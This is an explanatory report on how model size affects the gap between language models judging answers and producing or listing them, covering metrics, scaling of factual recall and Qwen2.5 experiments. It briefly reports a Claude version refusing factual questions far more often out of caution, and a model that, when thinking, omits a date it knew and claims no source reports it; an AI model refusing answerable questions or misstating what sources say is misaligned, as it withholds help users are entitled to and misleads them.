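# Model size and the gap between recognising and producing correct answers in language models

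## What it means to judge, to produce and to list answers

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adding one token, and repeating. A model has to come up with "Paris" on its own to answer "What is the capital of France?", but it only has to say yes or no to answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" Models often get a yes/no question right and the matching open one wrong. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts*.

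Similarly, when a question has several right answers, a model may accept every one that someone proposes and still leave out half of them when it writes the list itself. This matters in practice because developers now have models write answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used to grade other answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, point out that omissions from such a key are hard to catch, because a reviewer can strike out a wrong entry but has to think of a missing one. Larger models know more than smaller ones, but researchers disagree about whether they also close the gap between recognising and producing right answers.

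In this report, *judging* means saying whether a given candidate answer is correct. It is also called verification, discrimination or execution in papers. *Producing*, usually called generation, means giving a correct answer without being shown a candidate. *Listing*, or enumeration, means producing every correct answer to a question.

### Sizes, families and versions

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. A 3B model has three billion parameters. Developers often release a model family, a group of models of different sizes with similar design and training. Much of the evidence on the gap comes from Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the family has seven openly available sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text.

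Comparing models within the same family removes many confounders. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, notes that the models it compares differ in training data, later tuning, architecture, how they split text into tokens, and how they pick their output. Even size is unknown for some models, such as GPT-5.5, whose parameter count OpenAI does not disclose.

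Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Chen and colleagues chose Qwen2.5 so that size would be the only variable, but its architecture also varies somewhat. The 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model only 28, and the three smallest models use one table of weights to read tokens in and write them out, while the larger ones use two. Training data can differ too. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports that in the older Qwen2 family, the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the 1.5B, 7B and 72B models on about 7 trillion. A jump between two neighbouring sizes may therefore come from something other than size, though a steady trend over a whole family is still decent evidence about size.

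Most sizes also come in two versions. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into an *instruction-tuned* model, which answers requests. For Qwen2.5, this training used over a million worked examples, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs. When Chen and colleagues gave the base 7B model a few sample tasks and then a new one, it often answered and then went on to invent more lists and rules. Nearly all their other measurements use instruction-tuned models, and they worry that such tuning rewards short, decisive replies, which would shorten the models' lists.

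The last setting is how the model picks each token. Under *greedy decoding* it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. Under *sampling*, a token with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five. Many recent models can also write intermediate text, here called *thinking*, before the final answer. Chen and colleagues' main experiments use greedy decoding and no thinking, so they measure what a model does in a single pass.

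### One list of fifteen words

In the simplest of their tests, the model sees 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". On average 4.89 of the words satisfy the rule. Here is a list in the same style:

garden, ladder, stone, ribbon, market, copper, plate, window, pillow, forest, candle, kitten, river, basket, silver

Five words qualify: ladder, ribbon, copper, pillow and kitten. The listing task is to write down all of them and nothing else. Suppose a model writes "ladder, pillow, kitten, candle". Three of its four words are right, so its *precision*, the share of listed items that are correct, is 3/4 = 0.75. It found three of the five true members, so its *coverage*, the share of all correct items that it listed, is 3/5 = 0.60. (Papers call this recall, a word that also has a meaning in the study of memory.) The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

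$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} = 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that gives a very short list scores low even if every word on it is right.

To judge the same items, the model answers 15 separate questions, each asking whether one word contains a double letter. Suppose it answers yes for all five words that have one, and also for "window" and "candle". Its answer set then has seven words, five of them correct. Precision is 0.71, coverage is 1, and F1 is 0.83.

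The *gap* is a model's judging score minus its producing or listing score on the same items. In this example the scores are 0.83 and 0.67, and the gap is 0.17 when calculated from the unrounded scores. Both tasks give the model the rule and all the words it needs, so it does not have to recall anything from memory. The set of right answers is also complete by construction, so the grader cannot mark a correct word wrong for being missing from a dictionary.

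### Chance, and scores that correct for it

Random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right on average, but it almost never produces the right answer to an open question, such as the capital of a country. A model that scores 50% at judging answers and 0% at producing them therefore has a gap of 50 points, even though it may only be guessing. Judging scores need to be compared with chance for this reason.

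The score expected by chance depends on the proportion of candidates that are true. The table compares the judge from the example with two that answer without using the word.

| Answers to the 15 questions | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to seven words, five of them true members | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Always yes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always no | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |

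*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of true candidates that the judge accepts (here 5 of 5) and the share of false candidates that it rejects (here 8 of 10). Any judge that ignores the candidate scores 0.5 on average, whatever the mix of true and false candidates.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this measure over plain accuracy and F1, because both of those change with the proportion of true candidates. In the example, if half the candidates were true instead of a third, a judge with the same two rates would have an F1 of 0.91 instead of 0.83, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.90. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In one of their cases, only 8.3% of 1,000 items were positive, and one judge caught 76% of these while another caught 57%. Accuracy and F1 were both higher for the second judge, because it raised fewer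 false alarms among the many negatives, but balanced accuracy was higher for the first, at 0.81 to 0.75. They also use Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so that chance scores zero. The judge in the example has a J of 0.80.

Davidson and colleagues correct for chance slightly differently, by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the likelier answer. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a judge that always says yes scores 0.9, so only the score above 0.9 counts. They add that the choice of wrong candidates matters, because "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

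Listing has its own baseline score. A model that copies out all 15 words without applying the rule gets a precision of 0.33, a coverage of 1 and an F1 of 0.50.

### Why judging might be easier

Judging ends in one decision between two words. Listing takes a chain of decisions, and Chen and colleagues write it as a product. The probability that a model writes the items $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and then ends the list is

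$$p(\text{stop} \mid e_1, \dots, e_k) \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(e_i \mid e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})$$

Each factor in the product corresponds to choosing the next item given those already written, and the factor in front corresponds to choosing to stop. In the example, the model stopped before listing "ribbon" and "copper". The procedure did not require it to consider and reject "copper", whereas in the yes/no version it must judge every word. Stopping after listing three of the five correct words also limits coverage to 0.60, even if the model would judge all 15 words correctly.

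There is a more general argument, which also covers questions with a single answer. To produce a valid answer a model must in effect have sorted the valid candidates from the invalid ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem about base models. They make a judge out of the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible but wrong statements. Then they test this judge on a mix of half valid and half randomly chosen wrong statements, and prove that

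$$\text{producing error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judging error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the fraction is negligible. A model that misjudges 20% of birthday statements will therefore get at least about 40% wrong when it produces them.

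The bound holds because either kind of judging mistake means the model puts probability on wrong statements. If the judge accepts a wrong statement, the model is fairly likely to write it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability has gone to wrong statements. The factor of two appears because each kind of mistake has only half weight in the half-and-half test.

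The theorem explains less of the gap between judging and producing than it first seems to. Judging errors run from 0 to 50%, where 50% is a coin toss, while producing errors run from 0 to 100%, so some of the factor of two is a difference of scale. The theorem limits producing accuracy to roughly the chance-corrected judging score (Youden's J), but doesn't require it to be any lower. The theorem's judge is also a threshold on probabilities, which may not agree with the "yes" a chat model gives in words.

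### Recognition and recall in people

Psychologists have long studied a similar contrast in human memory. In a recognition test, people see an item and say whether they have met it before, while in a recall test they have to produce it from memory. On one long-standing account, recall is a search followed by the same kind of decision that recognition needs, so it has one more step that can fail.

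Naim, Katkov and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall*, measured recognition and recall in the same people. Participants saw up to 512 words, one after another. In the recognition test, they then picked the word they had seen from a pair. If they chose correctly a fraction $c$ of the time on a list of $L$ words, the estimated number still in memory is $M = L(2c - 1)$, which corrects for guessing in the same way as Youden's J. The number of words people recalled was very close to $\sqrt{3\pi M/2}$, which is about 9 when 16 are in memory and about 22 when 100 are, so the share recalled shrinks as the number in memory grows. In their model, each recalled word leads to the one most similar to it, and recall ends when the chain starts to loop through words already recalled.

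Recognition is not better than recall on every measure. According to *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition*, people recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better. Participants in the *Sleep and False Memory Production* experiment had more correct memories in the recognition test than in the recall test, but also more false ones. Similarly, a judge that says yes too readily accepts more wrong answers.

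For a language model, *recall* means producing a fact stored in its weights when asked for it. Researchers call a fact *encoded* when the model can complete it in a context like its training text, which they take as evidence that the fact is stored. The human comparison fits questions that a model answers from its weights, such as capitals or synonyms. It cannot explain a gap on the 15-word lists, because the model can see every candidate during both tasks.

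### Kinds of gap

That difference between tasks is one reason Davidson and colleagues separate three kinds of gap. A *factual* gap lies between recalling a fact and recognising it. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and trace both to particular sentences in the training data. A *computational* gap lies between solving a problem, such as a large sudoku, and checking a solution. These answers also have a clear standard, but the ability seems to draw on many scattered training examples. An *aesthetic* gap lies between telling good work from bad and making good work. Language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, but there is no objective score to show which output is better.

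Davidson and colleagues describe solving as "provably harder" than checking for many problems, and refer to the distinction between P (problems that computers can solve quickly) and NP (problems whose solutions they can check quickly). That overstates what mathematicians know, because no one has proved that P and NP differ. The word lists don't fit this scheme well either. They are closest to the computational kind, because the model applies a rule rather than recalling a fact, but finding double letters in 15 words involves no hard search. A result about one kind of gap may not apply to another. For example, more exposure to a fact could close a factual gap without helping the model find double letters.

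### Four views

Researchers have reached four different conclusions about the gap. Chen and colleagues find that it persists, with models better at judging answers than listing them at every Qwen2.5 size tested. Davidson and colleagues find that a factual gap tends to close once training has covered the fact well enough. Others report that the useful part of the gap, which is how much a model can improve by filtering its own answers, grows with model size when measured relative to the errors left to fix. There is also evidence that judging fails specifically on answers the model wrote itself, so a high score on judging other answers is a poor guide to how well a model can check its own work.

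## How knowledge and list-making grow with parameter count

Researchers on every side of the dispute accept that larger models have more knowledge and write more accurate lists, and they have measured how fast both improve with size. Much of the gain in knowledge comes from rarer facts, because fairly small models have already learned the most common ones. Even the largest models leave many answers out of their lists.

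### Ten references on each of 24 topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list from memory ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", which has 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32.

They ran every reference through SourceVerify, an automated checker that searches for the work and compares up to five details. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) have a weight of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A detail that matches scores 1, one that contradicts the record scores −1, and one that the checker cannot confirm scores 0. Abbreviations and partial matches earn something in between, and details that the model left out don't count. The weighted average is the reference's authenticity, with negative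 values set to zero. For example, suppose a model gives the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year, and no identifier. Its authenticity is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 - 0.15}{0.75} = 0.60$$

A language model, Kimi K2, then rated the reference as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The reference's *quality* is the product of the two numbers, so the example would score 0.30 if it were partly relevant.

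Quality is essentially a graded version of precision. It does not measure coverage, because a model that has learned ten papers on climate change can score as well as one that has learned ten thousand. Smith and colleagues also point out that models may list the references they are most confident about, and the score would then overstate their overall knowledge of the topic. The experiment did not test whether models could judge references supplied by someone else, so it measures only the production side of the gap.

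### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues base their explanation of these results on *superposition*. A neural network represents each concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, and retrieving one concept also retrieves traces of others. Two random directions in a space with $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves this noise. A concept that appears more often in the training data has a stronger signal, and the model recalls it if that signal is stronger than the noise.

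Suppose a concept with frequency $f$ has a signal of $f^b$. The model then recalls it if $f^b > 1/\sqrt{N}$. Word and concept frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$. (Smith and colleagues estimate $a$ at about 1.23 for scholarly concepts.) Putting this into the condition and solving for $k$ gives, up to a constant factor,

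$$k < N^{1/(2ab)}$$

The model therefore recalls concepts down to a cutoff in the ranking, and a larger $N$ moves the cutoff further down. Smith and colleagues also assume that $N$ grows as a power of the parameter count $P$, and that a concept's frequency grows as a power of the number of works on its topic, $S$. The logarithm of the recalled share is then a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$. They convert this sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They say the theory motivates this choice but doesn't prove it.

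They fitted the formula to 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. These ranged from 1B to 405B and came from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The result was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

$P$ must be in billions, because counting single parameters would put every model's score close to 1. For an 8B model on the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum is $1.337 + 2.796 - 5.19 = -1.057$, and the predicted quality is 0.26. The table compares this prediction with those for larger models and for the rarest topic.

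| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a 405B model does worse on the rare topic than a 70B model does on the common one. The coefficients also imply that making a model ten times larger helps as much as having over a thousand times more works on the topic. I would not read too much into that ratio, because a topic with more works also has more papers to remember. The number of works is therefore a poor measure of how often the model saw any one of them.

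The formula accounts for 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between families. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with the same parameter count, had 0.05.

The fit is better within single families, where size explains 74% to 94% of the variance in quality. A tenfold increase in size raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 in Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Qwen's slope was steeper, at 0.37, partly because its smallest model scored close to zero. These fits use very few models. Mistral and Qwen have three each, and Llama has six, including two versions at 70B and two at 405B.

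### Floor, ramp and ceiling

The logistic curve is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top, and the lists differ in each part. At the bottom, models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

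Errors in references become less severe as the Llama models get larger. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the 8B model, 63% from the 70B model and 72% from the 405B model. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. At all three sizes, the remaining references were to real papers but had some wrong details.

Scores start to level off among the top models. The best closed models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the closed models' scores were not a hard limit.

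Citation counts are a separate way to check whether larger models recall rarer facts. If highly cited papers appear more often in training data, small models should recall mainly those papers, and Smith and colleagues found that they do. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B base model. Across ten dense models, the median fell by more than half for each tenfold increase in size.

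Progress on the rarest topics is slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on dropout prevention. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are more than 20 times larger than the largest model they tested, so neither is a reliable forecast. Ten references would be nearly a third of the 32 works that OpenAlex lists on the topic, and it is unclear whether any amount of general scaling would make a model memorise that much of such a small literature.

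The experiment was also limited to English-language references and a single prompt. The researchers did not have the models' training data and could not vary size while holding training fixed. They treated the 384 observations as independent, although many share a model or a topic, which makes the fitted coefficients look more certain than they are.

Matthew Smith, who designed the study and ran the checks, has a financial stake in the result because he co-founded SourceVerify. The other four researchers compared SourceVerify with human raters and left out Smith's ratings. Its results matched the human ratings in 94.4% of 301 cases. All 17 disagreements were real papers that it failed to confirm, and it never accepted a fabricated one. Its mistakes therefore lowered scores and seem unlikely to have created the trend with model size.

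### How much a parameter can store

A model can only recall a fact that its weights contain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information the weights can hold, using made-up biographies that gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. Because the researchers chose these details at random, they could calculate how much information each contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to store (a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options). A birth city was one of 200, which takes about 8 bits. A whole biography, including the name, takes roughly 50 bits.

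Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million people, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had to be storing. The maximum was consistently about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people. After further training, the models could also answer questions about the facts, so they had not simply memorised sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

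However, the models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut this loss to a factor of two. Parameter count therefore limits how much a model can know, but two models of the same size can store very different amounts within that limit.

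Knowledge capacity also depends on the precision of the stored weights. Compressing each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but compressing to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Parameter count alone can therefore be a misleading way to compare a compressed model with an uncompressed one.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the parameter count. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the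 extra precision was not used for memorisation.

These two estimates are compatible, because memorising a random string is a different task from learning a fact well enough to use it in an answer. A third experiment suggests that the number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to randomly labelled data and reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. In all three experiments, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size. None of them measured how much of its stored knowledge an ordinary chat model can recall when asked. Other researchers have examined this in Google's Gemma 3 family.

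### Why rare facts need large models

Test scores grow only with the logarithm of model size, even if capacity grows in proportion to size. Allen-Zhu and Li warn against reading a test score as a measure of total knowledge. On one benchmark of world knowledge, LLaMA-70B scored 63.6% and LLaMA-7B 48.9%, but the larger model may know far more than 1.3 times as much. Both models know the common facts. The larger one may know many times more rare facts, but there are too many of these for a test to include more than a few.

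By 2023, Kandpal and colleagues had found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the relevant entity. Within the BLOOM family, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues had also found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular entities, and that looking up a document helped with the others.

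*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) extends this to much larger models. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. Scores on the easiest tier were already near the maximum, while those on the hardest barely improved with size. The fourth tier improved most, by about 30 points per tenfold increase. The tiers are at different points on the same curve as the reference lists, in which scores start low, rise with size and then level off.

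Part of this trend comes from how the questions were selected. Li sorted them using six models of increasing size and discarded any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removed about 15% of the candidates, including some that may have been counterexamples to the trend. But the trend doesn't depend entirely on this filter. On SimpleQA, a factual benchmark that others built without it, size accounted for 90% of the variance in scores among the ten open models with published results.

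Li also found no clear evidence that newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that relies more on reasoning, they rose by about 2 points a month. Better training has evidently improved small models' reasoning a lot without helping them store noticeably more facts. If so, listing rare facts from memory should depend more on size than listing words that fit a rule, where the model is given all the candidates.

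Many recent large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, Li found that total parameter count explained 67% of the variance in factual scores, compared with 41% for the number of parameters used per token. Smith and colleagues likewise found that mixture-of-experts models followed the general trend when plotted by total size.

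The other complication is that models sometimes decline to answer. Claude Opus scored 73.5% on Li's questions at version 4.6 but 61.9% at version 4.8, which refused much more often. Li attributes the drop mainly to caution, since a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Lists have a similar problem, because a cautious model will leave out an item it knows but isn't sure of.

Size also matters more for factual knowledge than for linguistic competence. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence, and that knowledge improved about twice as fast with size. Size matters less when a model can read the answer instead of recalling it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests nanochat, a small open model family whose training text is public, and reports that larger versions answered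 more questions from memory. Showing a model a passage from its training data that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest version and by 1.9 for the largest.

### Knowing when a list is complete

To write a complete list, a model also has to know how many items there are. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, isolated this problem with invented diaries. Each diarist wrote one to eight numbered entries, each with one to eight details, such as the weather or the writer's mood. The researchers trained models on all the entries as separate documents, along with examples of how to list the entries of 90% of the diarists. They then asked the models to recall, in order, every entry by each remaining diarist. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors.

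The researchers tested three families of models: OPT and Pythia, which continue a given text, and Flan-T5, which has a separate component for reading the question. The largest model in each family had about 3 billion parameters. With 8,000 diarists, small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones usually recalled the right number. Flan-T5 models of every size recalled a seemingly random number until the researchers increased the number of diarists to 32,000, after which the larger ones did better too.

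The errors were mostly in the number of entries, not their content. Longer entries were no more likely to contain mistakes, and lists of eight entries were no less accurate than lists of one. On the dataset with 32,000 diarists, the smallest Flan-T5 model got 13.1% of its lists right, close to the one in eight expected from a model that reproduces every entry perfectly but picks the length of the list at random. The 125-million-parameter OPT model got 91.9% right on the same data.

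When all of a diarist's entries were in one training document, Flan-T5 models of every size scored nearly perfectly, which shows that they could write out a full list they had seen as a single text. The difficulty was in combining facts from separate documents, as a model must do for most real lists.

Size was not the only factor. The same 70-million-parameter Pythia model scored 21.6% when it started from its pretrained weights and 45.5% when it started from random ones. The task is also easier than producing most lists, because the entries are numbered, which fixes their order, and the model has to recall at most eight of them. Prato and colleagues show that the ability to stop at the right point can improve with size, but they don't show that it does so for longer lists with no natural order.

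A mistake early in a list could also cause more mistakes later. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in prose answers from Qwen3 models, though not in lists. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one at 0.6B, and 1.71 times as likely at 8B. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, but the 8B model made unsupported claims less often than the 0.6B model, even immediately after a mistake. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% at 0.6B to 29% at 8B. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to 50%.

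### Two accounts of the same fact

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests coverage with the shortest possible list, one of two items. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, contains 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. Models were prompted to state all the values they recalled if reputable sources differed. An answer was complete if it gave both accounts, partial if it gave only one, and failed if it gave neither or included a wrong value.

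The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions, only one on 45.3%, and neither on 2.4%. The Qwen3.5 family shows how these shares change with size.

| Qwen3.5 model | Both accounts | Only one | Failed | Both, as a share of answers that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |
| 4B | 9.7% | 39.0% | 51.3% | 19.9% |
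| 9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
| 27B | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| 35B | 21.0% | 55.9% | 23.0% | 27.3% |
| 122B | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |

Larger models did better at both parts of the task, but the gains were unequal. The 397B model gave at least one right account, with no wrong ones, on more than 91% of questions, but nearly two-thirds of those answers left out the other account. On a test that accepted either answer, the family's scores would approach the maximum, even though most of its lists of two were incomplete. Some models in the family are mixture-of-experts models, but the trend is steady enough that this difference in design probably doesn't explain it.

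How often each account appears in the training data seems to matter separately. Pan and colleagues did not have the models' own training data, so they counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus and estimated the effect of each count while holding the other fixed. When the more common account had more supporting documents, models failed less often but gave more partial answers. When the rarer account had more, they gave complete answers more often, by about 15 percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation. These results are only correlations, but they fit the signal-to-noise explanation, in which the second answer needs a strong enough signal of its own.

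Different models often missed different accounts. Choosing the best answer to each question from all 32 models would raise the share of complete answers to 81.2%. On the other 206 questions, no model gave both accounts. On the founding year of Grameen Bank, for example, 27 models gave only one of the two years, 1974 or 1976, and five gave neither.

A model may omit an account that it remembers. When asked for the date of Marilyn Monroe's death, the 4B Qwen3.5 model gave both August 4 and August 5 without thinking. With thinking, it gave only August 5 and added that no reputable source reports a different date. Across the benchmark, thinking slightly reduced the share of complete answers at 2B and 4B, and raised it by 0.7 to 4.4 points in the models from 9B up. Pan and colleagues did not show the models each account and ask whether any source reports it, so we cannot tell from their results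 how many of the missing answers the models would have recognised.

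## The case that judging stays ahead at every size

Most of the list-making experiments so far measured only one side of the gap, but Chen and colleagues measured both. In their main experiment, four sizes of Qwen2.5 listed and judged answers to the same items, and judging scored higher than listing at every size on every test. The gap narrowed with model size on some tests but not on others.

### Four tests without a model as grader

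Chen and colleagues took every correct answer from a fixed rule, a dictionary or the result of running code. Researchers often use a language model to grade answers, but that would be circular here because the experiment measures how well models judge correctness.

The word lists follow the pattern of the 15-word example in the first section. A program drew the words at random from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and paired them with one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". It redrew any list in which fewer than two words, or more than 13, satisfied the rule. The number lists work the same way but use whole numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime". In both tests, the model's input includes every candidate.

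In the synonym test, the model has to generate the candidates itself. It is given a definition with an example sentence and lists every English word with that meaning. The correct answers are the three to eight words that WordNet groups under the definition. The judging questions cover those words and some near misses, such as antonyms and broader terms. Each of these three tests has 240 items.

The fourth test uses code. No one can list every correct program for a task, so the model writes a *test suite*, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. The suite implicitly defines the acceptable programs as those that pass all its checks. The tasks were the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval+, a benchmark with strict tests of its own. Chen and colleagues collected 2,464 solutions written by two Qwen2.5 models, of which 1,560 passed the strict tests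 and 904 failed. Each model judged these solutions by reading them, and the researchers ran the same solutions through the suite it had written. They then calculated one F1 score for the model's own verdicts and another for its suite's verdicts.

All four tests have weaknesses. The word and number rules are very simple, WordNet is incomplete, and even strict tests can miss a bug. But these weaknesses have little in common, so a gap that appears in all four tests probably doesn't come from any one weakness. The models used greedy decoding and no thinking. Before comparing sizes, Chen and colleagues chose the gap on the word and number lists as their main outcome, and they describe their comparisons between model families as exploratory.

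### Results at four sizes

The table gives the Qwen2.5 results. For code, the F1 of the test suite takes the place of the listing score.

| Test | Score | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Listing F1 | 0.259 | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.483 |
| | Judging F1 | 0.599 | 0.657 | 0.761 | 0.769 |
| | Gap | 0.340 | 0.252 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Number lists | Listing F1 | 0.660 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.787 |
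| | Judging F1 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| | Gap | 0.276 | 0.301 | 0.218 | 0.213 |
| Synonyms | Coverage | 0.233 | 0.364 | 0.448 | 0.581 |
| | Listing F1 | 0.153 | 0.248 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| | Judging F1 | 0.331 | 0.699 | 0.599 | 0.786 |
| | Gap | 0.178 | 0.451 | 0.388 | 0.596 |
| Code | Test-suite F1 | 0.484 | 0.311 | 0.442 | 0.586 |
| | Judging F1 | 0.763 | 0.853 | 0.742 | 0.895 |
| | Gap | 0.279 | 0.542 | 0.300 | 0.309 |

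On word lists, the gap narrows between 3B and 7B and then stays steady. On number lists it narrows overall, on synonyms it widens, and on code it rises and falls without a clear trend.

### Word and number lists

From 7B to 72B, the word-list gap stayed between 0.25 and 0.29, and the 95% confidence intervals for these three sizes overlap. Chen and colleagues conclude that listing improves with size but never catches up with judging. That is a fair description up to 14B, but between 14B and 72B listing and judging each rose by only 0.008. The gap persists over that range because both abilities stalled, so the results there are weak evidence about whether listing would catch up.

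One possible reason for the stall is that models are bad at spelling, because they process text as tokens rather than letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with over 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. They point out that a model may process the word as four chunks, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". Three of the four word-list rules are about particular letters and the fourth is about length, so they may not be much easier for a much larger model.

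The word-list scores are also low. Copying out a typical list without applying the rule would earn an F1 of about 0.49, and none of the four models clearly beat that when listing. Answering yes to every word would earn about the same score for judging. All four models beat that, though the 3B model did so by only about 0.11. Much of the 3B model's gap therefore comes from very poor listing rather than good judging.

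Which model judges better also depends on the measure. The 7B model had a higher judging F1 than the 3B model but a lower accuracy (0.735 against 0.826). This happens when a model accepts more of the true words but also more of the false ones.

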